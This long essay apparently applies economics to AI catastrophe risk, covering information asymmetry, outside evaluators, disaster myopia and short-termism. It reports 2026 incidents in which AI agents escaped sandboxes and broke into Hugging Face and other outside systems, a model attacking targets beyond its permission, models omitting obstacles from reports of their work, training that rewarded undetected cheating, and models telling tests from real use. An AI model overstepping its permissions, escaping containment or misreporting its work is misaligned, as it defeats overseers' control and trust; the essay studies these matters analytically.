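Which model fits better depends partly on how rivals react when a developer slows down. If Anthropic delayed training its next model and its competitors also slowed, restraint would look more like a stag hunt. If they used the time to gain ground, Tan's assumption would look more realistic. The reaction of every developer close to the frontier matters, in China as well as the United States, because even one that keeps going can preserve the danger for all.

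The effect of competition also depends on where the danger comes from. If each developer's systems add a risk of their own, the loss no longer cancels completely. If the danger comes mainly from whichever system crosses some threshold first, one more competitor may add little risk directly, though it may push the others to hurry. Investigations of smaller accidents could help distinguish these cases by showing whether the causes were specific to one company or common to how they all train models.

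The value of coming second also matters. Anthropic released its first chatbot after OpenAI's and still became a trillion-dollar company, so being later has not been ruinous so far. Tan's strict version, in which the follower gets nothing, assumes that a future system will give its owner lasting dominance, which no current product does. Evidence that a lead in AI research compounds would support that assumption. If rivals keep catching up within months, developers have less to fear from waiting.

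Restraint also requires developers to roughly agree on the risk. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer that puts the risk at 20% would hold back if it trusted its rivals to do the same, but one that puts it at 2% would build anyway. The first developer would then face a rival that won't stop, and the size of the catastrophe may no longer affect its decision.

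## What outsiders cannot know about the risk

Developers disagree about the risk even though each can study its own systems. Customers, investors, insurers and governments have much less information. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows facts about risk or quality that the others cannot check. It can stop a careful developer from earning anything for its care, even when customers would gladly pay for it.

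### The market for lemons

George Akerlof explained a problem in the used car market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price.

Suppose customers would pay $100 a month for an AI system they knew was safe and $50 for one they knew was unsafe. The safe system costs $80 a month to supply and the unsafe one $40. If customers could tell them apart, both would sell, and the safe one would create more value. If they can't, and half the systems on the market are safe, they will pay at most the average, $75. The safe system loses money at that price, so its developer withdraws it. Customers then realise that only unsafe systems are left and pay no more than $50.

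Safe systems can stay on the market if they make up at least 60% of it, because the average is then at least $80. But developers, unlike owners of used cars, choose the quality of what they sell. If three-quarters of systems are safe and the price is $87.50, a safe developer earns $7.50 a month per customer but could earn $47.50 by selling an unsafe system instead. If every developer does this, only unsafe systems remain.

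Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names can help. A carmaker's guarantee is convincing because honouring it would be expensive if the cars were bad. An AI developer can guarantee its product against ordinary faults in the same way, but if it guaranteed against a $20 trillion catastrophe, it could pay out no more than the company is worth. A brand name helps only if customers eventually find out how good the product was.

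### Quality that buyers never observe

A shopper can see the colour of a shirt before buying it and can judge a restaurant meal after eating it. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described a third kind of quality, which the buyer can't judge even after use. A driver whose car runs well after a mechanic replaces a part may never learn whether the part needed replacing. Economists now call such products credence goods.

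Customers can easily judge some kinds of AI safety. A bank, for example, soon notices if a model invents account balances. Protection against a rare catastrophe is an extreme credence good, meaning one whose quality customers struggle to judge even after using it. Suppose a careful developer's systems have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless developer's have a 1% chance. After ten years without a catastrophe, a customer who started out 50% confident that its developer was careful should be only about 52% confident. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 325 years without one. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late for the customer to switch developers.

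### Who could put a price on the risk

To pay the right amount for safety, customers would need to know how much each system adds to the chance of a catastrophe. Most can test only whether a system does their work. Even perfectly informed customers would pay mainly for their own protection, so better information would not remove the externality.

A company's prospectus lists dangers but not their probabilities, which investors need to value its shares. Investors also have little reason to look for these probabilities, because the resulting error in the share price is small. If a $1 trillion developer has a 0.5% risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out its value, and investors believe the risk is 0.1%, its shares are overpriced by about $4 billion. That is 0.4% of their value, and share prices often move by more than that in a day.

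An insurer would need to tell safe developers from dangerous ones before it could set a premium. Suppose it offers $10 billion of cover to each of the two developers above. The fair annual premium is $10 million for the careful one and $100 million for the careless one. An insurer that can't distinguish them might charge both $55 million. The careful developer would probably decline, and the insurer would lose money on average by covering the careless one. Watching developers' behavior would help, but the insurer would still have to know which precautions work.

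Regulators can demand information that private parties cannot, but they need to know what to ask for and have the staff to check the answers. The legal scholar Noam Kolt lists getting accurate, current information about advanced AI among the hard problems of designing regulation. Governments have some capable testers, but those testers need time and access. The UK's AI Security Institute couldn't verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on the company's word.

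### What developers disclose

Two indices compare what developers reveal. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators covering subjects such as training data, the model itself and its use after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from stricter indicators and the addition of four companies that scored poorly. But Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

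IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes these differences mainly to each company's own priorities, not to incentives across the industry. The four companies that sell only to other businesses disclosed much more than the rest about how they built their models. Business customers may be better at demanding information before they sign a contract, although four companies are too few to be sure.

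Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using public material and the companies' survey answers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The existential safety grades cover how well each company has prepared for the most extreme risks.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
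|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D− | F |

The experts could grade only what they saw, so a company that kept good safeguards secret would score badly, and one that ignored its own impressive policy might score well. Neither index estimates the chance that a company will cause a catastrophe, so an insurer could not base a premium on either.

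Incidents are harder to present favourably than policies, but outsiders may hear of them late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

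Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's models also got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into outside organisations' systems. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, although the tests dated back to April. Some of that delay may be due to slow detection rather than secrecy.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website and reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Outsiders cannot check that count without the company's records.

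### When developers do not know either

OpenAI's week of ignorance after the attack points to a different problem. Some critics of the economic argument think that AI's externalities are much like those of other technologies, and that the main difficulty is that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of widespread AI use. Even developers with sound incentives might then act unwisely because they don't know the consequences. If so, the world needs research into AI's effects more than it needs a tax.

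There is good evidence that neither outsiders nor developers fully know the risk. Researchers told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that tests often can't predict how a system will behave in the real world. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Kolt adds that people observe only the abilities they test for, and a system may have others.

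The remedy depends on whether the developer knows the risk or nobody does. Suppose a new system would bring $100 billion of benefits, of which the developer would keep $30 billion. The system is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 2% risk of the $20 trillion catastrophe, of which the developer would bear $1 trillion. If the developer knows which is true, a government could send in inspectors or make the developer reveal the answer. If nobody knows, disclosure rules would reveal nothing, but suppose that $5 billion of research would settle the question.

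| Expected net gain ($ billion) | Release without research | Do the research and release only if harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Society | −100 | 45 |
| Developer | 20 | 10 |

The research is worth much more to society than it costs, but the developer is better off without it. Even if the developer learned that its system was dangerous, it would still expect to gain $10 billion from the release, so the findings wouldn't change its decision. They might even hurt the developer, because victims could later cite them in court. A developer's incentives therefore affect what anyone finds out, and the externality causes some of the shared ignorance about the risk.

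A tax of $200 billion, the expected harm, would stop the release, but society would lose $100 billion of benefits if the system was harmless. If the government waived the tax for systems that research had shown to be harmless, the developer would expect to gain $10 billion from doing the research and nothing from skipping it. Taxes and research can therefore complement each other, provided the government can check the findings, which is difficult when the developer knows more about the system than the government does.

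### Outside testing as a signal

A safe developer can invite outsiders to test its systems and publish the results, without waiting for a government to inspect it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argued that outside assessments help to validate safety claims and guard against blind spots.

Economists call such a step a signal if it is worthwhile for a good seller but not for a bad one. In the lemons example, a customer who could trust a test would pay $100 for a system that passed and $50 for any other. Suppose testing costs the developer $5 a month per customer. A safe developer that is sure to pass earns $15, which is more than the $10 it could earn by selling an unsafe system. An unsafe developer gains $50 if it passes, so it won't pay for the test unless it has more than a 1 in 10 chance of passing. If an unsafe developer can choose easy questions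 or withhold awkward evidence, it is more likely to pass, and customers learn less from a pass.

A credible signal therefore needs a test that covers the version people will use and that dangerous systems usually fail. The evaluators must control what they examine and be free to publish a failure without losing income or access. Customers also need to know about anything the developer withheld. If trade secrets can explain any gap in a report, customers can't tell a developer hiding bad results from one protecting its methods.

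Evaluators do sometimes publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risks of its models and found that the report's conclusion was not adequately supported. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

### Evaluators inside the companies

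In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic and said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman matched the promise and spoke of "employee-like access".

The companies soon sought more control than this suggested, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that the description was not accurate for all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already worked with controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

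CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and certain details of how the models work. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aimed to close the gap between what evaluators and developers understand about a developer's systems.

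METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe how the redactions affected them. The redactions created an information asymmetry between readers and the researchers at both organisations. But the researchers also remained very uncertain, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

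OpenAI announced narrower arrangements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to control them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study one large training run, a smaller task than it had proposed.

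OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security and intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

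Some of the terms do make the signal more credible. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so OpenAI has less to gain from staying silent.

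Employees also have to feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three of them for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but the dispute alone may make other employees more cautious.

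Another weak point is that Anthropic will directly fund its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties.

Evidence from another industry suggests that they are right to worry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the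 plants cut their pollution.

Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants against a fixed limit, whereas AI evaluators are still working out what to measure. The plants also faced a regulator that could punish them, while no court can enforce the White House accord's promise of outside audits.

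## Neglect of disasters that have not happened yet

Even an honest audit does little good if its readers no longer believe a disaster can happen. Disaster myopia is the tendency to treat a rare disaster as less likely the longer it goes without happening. Guttentag and Herring (1986) used the idea in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* to explain why banks had lent so much to a few countries that later struggled to repay.

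Around the time the debt crisis broke in August 1982, eight of the ten largest American banks had each lent more than their shareholders' equity to Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Yugoslavia. The previous decade had given them little reason to worry. Citibank lost an average of 0.29% a year on its foreign loans between 1971 and 1980, compared with 0.70% on its domestic ones. Judging by the interest rates they charged, banks thought Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay were less likely to default in 1980 than in 1976, although Guttentag and Herring believe the danger was probably growing.

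### How quiet years breed confidence

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. By the 1970s, four decades had passed since countries last defaulted in large numbers, and few bankers who remembered those defaults were still working. Bankers who knew the history could tell themselves that new institutions, such as the International Monetary Fund, had made it irrelevant.

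Managers also have limited attention, so they tend to treat a probability as zero once it seems low enough. Their concern may therefore fade gradually and then disappear abruptly. A bank that lowers its estimate of a default from 2% to 1% may halve its reserves, but one that rounds the estimate down to zero has no reason to hold any. Guttentag and Herring cite Howard Kunreuther and colleagues' survey of 3,000 homeowners in areas prone to floods or earthquakes, whose insurance decisions were consistent with both habits.

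Bad news may not correct the mistake, because people who have already taken a large risk are reluctant to admit it was unwise. Banks kept increasing their lending until shortly before the crisis. Some of the money helped residents of the borrowing countries move their savings abroad. The banks could have noticed this, because they received some of those savings as deposits.

Many banks also made short-term loans, believing they could get out in time by refusing to renew them at the first sign of trouble. One well-informed bank might manage that, but a country cannot repay all its lenders at once. An AI developer that expects to pause when its models become dangerous is making a similar assumption. For the pause to work, the developer has to notice the danger in time and its rivals have to stop too.

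Competition can then drive out companies that remain cautious. Suppose two banks each lend $1 billion to a country with a 2% yearly chance of a default that would cost each bank half its loan. Each bank's expected loss is $10 million a year, so the careful bank charges an extra percentage point of interest to cover it. The other bank ignores the danger, charges less and takes the careful bank's customers. If no default happens for ten years, the careful bank may have left the market by the time one does.

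### What ten quiet years can show

If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of going ten years without one is 0.98^10, or about 82%. Most people who take such a risk for a decade will therefore see no disaster.

Years without a disaster should still lower the estimated risk slightly. If there has been one disaster in 50 years of records, the estimated yearly risk is 2%. After ten more years without a disaster, it falls to one in 60, or about 1.7%.

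| Further quiet years | Probability of seeing none if the risk is really 2% | Estimate from the longer record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 1.7% |
| 35 | 49% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 36% | 1.0% |
| 150 | 5% | 0.5% |

Someone who lowers their estimate of a disaster's probability from 2% to 1.7% after ten quiet years has learned from experience, but lowering it to zero would be myopic. In practice, learning and myopia are harder to tell apart because nobody knows the true risk. People who correctly judged the risk to be 2% can still suffer the disaster, and Guttentag and Herring concede that nobody can prove disaster myopia even after one occurs.

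The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same. Guttentag and Herring point out that centuries of flood records are useful if the landscape and climate are stable, but that the causes of economic shocks keep changing. AI changes even faster, so ten years without a disaster from weak systems are little evidence of how safe the first year with a much stronger one will be. For human extinction, the lack of a past disaster is even weaker evidence, because nobody would be alive to observe a record that included one.

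### Evidence from experiments, floods and banks

Ralph Hertwig and colleagues tested how people learn about rare events in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Half of the 100 students read a description of each gamble. The others had to learn the odds by pressing two buttons on a screen as often as they liked before making a choice that counted. In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Of those who learned by pressing the buttons, 72% took the gamble, compared with 36% of those who read the description.

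The students who learned by experience typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total. Someone who tries a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. Much of their mistake therefore came from small samples rather than from forgetting what they had seen.

Justin Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory by comparing flood insurance in American communities before and after large floods. The number of policies rose by about 9% in the year after a flood and returned to its old level over roughly a decade, although a flood does not make the next one any less likely. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, the increase was about a third as large. Gallagher concluded that the pattern best fits people who forget past floods or never knew about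 them.

A disaster that almost happens could warn people without harming them, but they often take the wrong lesson from it. In Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants judged the manager of a space mission who had made questionable decisions. The mission failed in one version, succeeded in another, and was saved only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, even though the decisions were the same in every version. In another exercise, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk with a Mars rover. Later work by the two researchers found that people become more careful if a near miss reminds them how close the disaster was.

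In the speech *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, Andrew Haldane (2009), then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, argued that banks had built their risk models on an unusually calm decade, from 1998 to 2007. Regulators told British banks to simulate the worst year in 25. The estimated fall in national output in such a year was 1.4% based on the 25 years before 2007, but 3.8% based on records going back to 1857.

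Haldane also calculated how much sellers of insurance against a fall in British share prices would have undercharged if they had relied on data from the calm decade. They would have charged about 45% too little for protection against any fall below the current price, and almost 90% too little for protection against falls of more than half. The rarest losses were the most underpriced, as disaster myopia predicts.

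But Haldane also tells a story that supports a different explanation. Before the crisis, officials asked a group of banks why they tested themselves only against mild shocks. One banker replied that nobody had any incentive to run severe tests, because in a severe shock the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank. Haldane thought the banker was right. A bank could therefore ignore a disaster that its staff knew was possible, because most of the loss would fall on others.

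### Whether AI developers misjudge the danger

Unlike the bankers of the 1970s, the heads of AI companies acknowledge that disaster is possible. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity is far too high to treat as zero. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic said the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. If they believe this and keep building it, a gap between private and social loss explains their behaviour better than a failure to imagine the disaster.

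Public statements are imperfect evidence of what people believe. The same column notes that leaders who call for a slowdown may want to save money, form a cartel or head off regulation. Someone can also believe that AI is dangerous in general while underestimating the danger from their own company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists overconfidence and availability bias among the AI industry's problems, separately from developers' inability to pay for the harm they cause. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and insurers would have more to offer if he is right, because they could charge developers for the risk every year, including years without a disaster. But insurers can be short-sighted too, and Haldane notes that AIG had lost more than $60 billion on contracts that insured against defaults.

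The explanations predict different behaviour after an incident. In the $1 trillion developer example, a developer that believes the starting risk is 0.1% when it is actually 1% spends nothing on safety. If an incident corrects that belief, the developer would start spending $3.5 billion, even if no customer, court or government has changed its behaviour. A developer that already believed the risk was 1% was spending $3.5 billion before the incident, and would spend more only if the incident increased its potential loss. If new penalties doubled that loss to $2 trillion, it would spend $6.9 billion.

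If misperception is the main problem, we would expect caution to rise sharply after an incident, including at companies that were not involved, and to fade over several years as people forget. If weak incentives are the main problem, we would expect developers to concentrate on precautions that outsiders notice or that cost little, and to resume risky work when stopping becomes expensive, even if everyone still remembers the incident.

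### After the Hugging Face intrusion

The events of 2026 offer a first test. A cybersecurity test of OpenAI's models led to an intrusion at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had switched off many of the models' usual safeguards for the test. According to a Harvard economist's column in Business Standard, the models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to leave their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep them off the internet. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (AI systems acting on their own) had joined the attack.

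OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For two weeks it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. The company reported on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

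Another OpenAI model gained limited internet access in September, and the company stopped all training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due that month. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised task or at telling users what it had done.

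| What the developer stopped | For how long | What had happened by December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks | Training resumed, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |
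| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed without live internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November |

Some of this looks like a company correcting a mistaken belief. OpenAI used its 11 days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its own systems, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that the intrusion had shown why it should not rely on sandboxes alone. It now monitors every internal use of its most advanced models that involves tools, and it says its new requirements slow down releases. If it had fully understood the danger, it would presumably have done more of this before July.

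OpenAI also reported an improvement on a test it based on the intrusion. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it will go beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, attacked targets outside its permission 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is encouraging, but a company that writes a test around one known failure can fix that failure and miss others. A few weeks later, OpenAI held back the next version of GPT-6 Astra over a similar problem.

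The release of GPT-6.2 Astra is more consistent with weak incentives. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the new models more often omit obstacles they met when describing their work. In early tests, they were also worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had given poor reporting to users as one reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. This time it released the model and said it was investigating the cause. The release came days before Anthropic sold shares to the public, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

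The comparison has limits. OpenAI may have judged GPT-6.2 Astra's faults milder than those of its cancelled predecessor, and it accepted a commercial cost by restricting the model's help with cybersecurity, even for some legitimate research. If 11 days were enough to repair the flaws, a planner who counted everyone's losses might also have resumed training on the same day. Outsiders cannot easily check whether that was long enough. In late October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had not verified OpenAI's repairs to weaknesses they had found in an earlier review, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

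The intrusion also changed both what people knew and, by bringing lawsuits and investigations closer, what OpenAI stood to lose. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate, and five months is too short to see whether caution fades as it did after Gallagher's floods. So far, it seems that OpenAI had underestimated particular ways its systems could fail, and the intrusion helped correct this. Its leaders had already acknowledged the wider danger, and the intrusion did not stop them from racing to release stronger models. One useful sign will be whether OpenAI keeps its most expensive new precautions through a long period without incidents. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. A developer could easily let such a rule lapse once the paperwork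 began to seem unnecessary.

### When vivid stories make a risk look larger

People who judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example can also overestimate it. Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978) that people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, though disease killed about 15 times as many. Accidents are more memorable and get more news coverage.

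This kind of mistake can kill people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) that about 350 more people than usual died on the roads in the last three months of that year, more than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes.

Hertwig's experiment gives further support to sceptics about AI risk. The students who learned from experience gave rare events too little weight, but those who read descriptions tended to give them too much. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so everyone who worries about one is relying on a description and may overestimate the danger. Engineers who use AI every day without serious trouble may underestimate it because they are relying on experience.

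An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that the incidents of 2026 have encouraged this kind of exaggeration. Its two authors, who say they have no special expertise in AI, note that every well-known case involved models under test, often with their safeguards off. They attribute the behavior of OpenAI's agents to training that had rewarded undetected cheating. They compare the tests to flights that push a prototype to its limits, which reveal faults without showing that passenger planes are about to crash. But they accept that AI could help people cause terrible harm, and they worry that talk of extinction distracts from that danger.

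The Business Standard columnist regards the intrusion as a serious warning but grants that the test was unrepresentative and that the models did no serious harm. Both facts are reasons not to treat the intrusion as a small catastrophe, but they are less reassuring because the sandbox was supposed to contain the models even with the safeguards off, and it failed. Taking much reassurance from them would be similar to the mistake made by Dillon and Tinsley's participants, who took a lucky outcome as evidence of good management.

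Exaggerated fear could offset part of the externality. In the $1 trillion example, a developer that counted only its own losses would spend the $18.4 billion that is best for society if it believed the starting risk was 20% instead of 1%. But people tend to fear the dangers they have heard the most memorable stories about. A developer frightened by the Hugging Face intrusion might spend heavily on sandboxes and neglect a danger that has not yet been in the news.

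## Short horizons of investors and managers

A manager who judges a danger correctly may still neglect it if the loss will probably come after they have sold their shares or changed jobs. Economists call it short-termism when a company gives up long-run value for near-term results. In theory, investors should prevent this. A share price depends on all of a company's future profits, so investors should pay less for shares in a company that damages next year's profit to make this year's look better.

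The economist Jeremy Stein showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) why this protection can fail. In his model, managers sacrifice future earnings to raise current ones, even though investors are rational and are not fooled.

### Cutting what investors cannot see

Managers in the model can raise this year's profit by cutting spending that investors can't observe separately, such as maintenance. Investors use that profit to help estimate the company's later earnings, but they can't tell how much of it came from better business or skipped maintenance.

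Suppose a company would earn $10 billion this year if it maintained its equipment properly. Each dollar of unexpected profit adds $5 to its market value, because investors think that part of the improvement will last. If the manager cuts maintenance by x billion dollars, this year's profit rises by x, but later profits fall by

x + x²/2

in today's money. The cut therefore destroys x²/2 of value, and a manager who cared only about the long run would cut nothing.

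This manager also cares about today's share price, perhaps because they plan to sell shares soon or the company needs to issue new ones. Suppose they count a dollar of today's market value as 20 cents of long-run value. Cutting one more dollar of maintenance adds $5 to the market value, which is worth $1 to the manager, and destroys x dollars of long-run value. The manager keeps cutting until the gain equals the loss, at x = 1, or $1 billion.

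Investors can do the same calculation, so they expect the cut and subtract $1 billion from whatever profit the company reports.

| | Investors expect full maintenance | Investors expect a $1 billion cut |
|---|---|---|
| Manager maintains fully and reports $10 billion | Shares correctly priced | Market value $5 billion too low |
| Manager cuts and reports $11 billion | Market value $5 billion too high | Shares correctly priced, but the company has lost $0.5 billion |

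The company ends up in the bottom right cell. A manager who went back to full maintenance would save the company $0.5 billion, but investors would read the $10 billion profit as a sign that business had worsened. The resulting $5 billion fall in market value matters as much to the manager as $1 billion of long-run value, so the manager keeps cutting maintenance. Everyone would be better off if the manager could promise to maintain the equipment, but investors have no way to check that the promise is kept.

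### Why catastrophe prevention is exposed

Safety spending is hard for investors to see. American accounting rules don't require a company to report it separately from other research, and some of it takes the form of staff time or a later release date, which never appears as an expense.

The benefits of safety spending are even harder to see than those of maintenance or research. A company that neglects maintenance will eventually have breakdowns, and one that neglects research will run out of new products, so the manager's successors at least find out. A developer that cuts work on preventing catastrophe will usually report higher profits this year and in every later year. In the $1 trillion example, cutting safety spending from $3.5 billion to $2.5 billion would raise the risk from 0.5% to 0.61%. Society's expected losses would rise by $22 billion, but there would still be a 99.4% chance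 that no catastrophe occurs.

We can add the pressure in Stein's model to that example. If safety spending lowers reported profit and investors can't see the reason, each dollar of it costs the developer's managers $2 instead of $1, counting the effect on the share price. The table shows how much they choose to spend and, in brackets, the total cost to society in spending and expected harm.

| Loss the managers count | No concern for today's share price | Pressure as in the maintenance example |
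|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $3.5 billion ($103.5 billion) | Nothing ($200 billion) |
| $20 trillion | $18.4 billion ($23.4 billion) | $15.0 billion ($25.0 billion) |

Share-price pressure lowers safety spending by about $3.5 billion in both rows. This is very harmful when the developer counts only its own losses, because it removes all the spending that remained. But even perfectly patient managers would spend far too little if they counted only their owners' losses. Impatient managers who counted everyone's losses would come close to the best result for society.

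### Evidence from finance chiefs and injured workers

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20 for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% of those surveyed said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. About 55% said they would delay a new project for the same reason, even if the delay meant a small loss of value. People may not act as they say they would in a survey, but executives have little reason to exaggerate a habit that makes them look bad.

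In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. Private companies have no daily share price, and their owners usually run them or watch them closely. The private companies invested roughly 7% of their assets a year and the listed ones roughly 4%. Listed companies also responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news.

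Companies choose whether to list, so the two groups may differ in ways the comparison missed. A later study of American tax returns, led by Naomi Feldman, found that listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in research, and that companies shifted their investment towards research after listing. Listing evidently gives companies money for long projects but also encourages them to neglect such projects, and economists haven't settled which effect is larger.

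The evidence closest to catastrophe prevention comes from *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), by Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel. They combined injury records that American workplaces reported to the federal safety regulator with data on whether each company met stock analysts' profit forecasts. A company that only just meets the forecast is more likely to have strained to do so than one that misses it or beats it easily. Injury and illness rates were roughly 10% higher at companies that only just met or beat their forecasts. These companies also had heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending.

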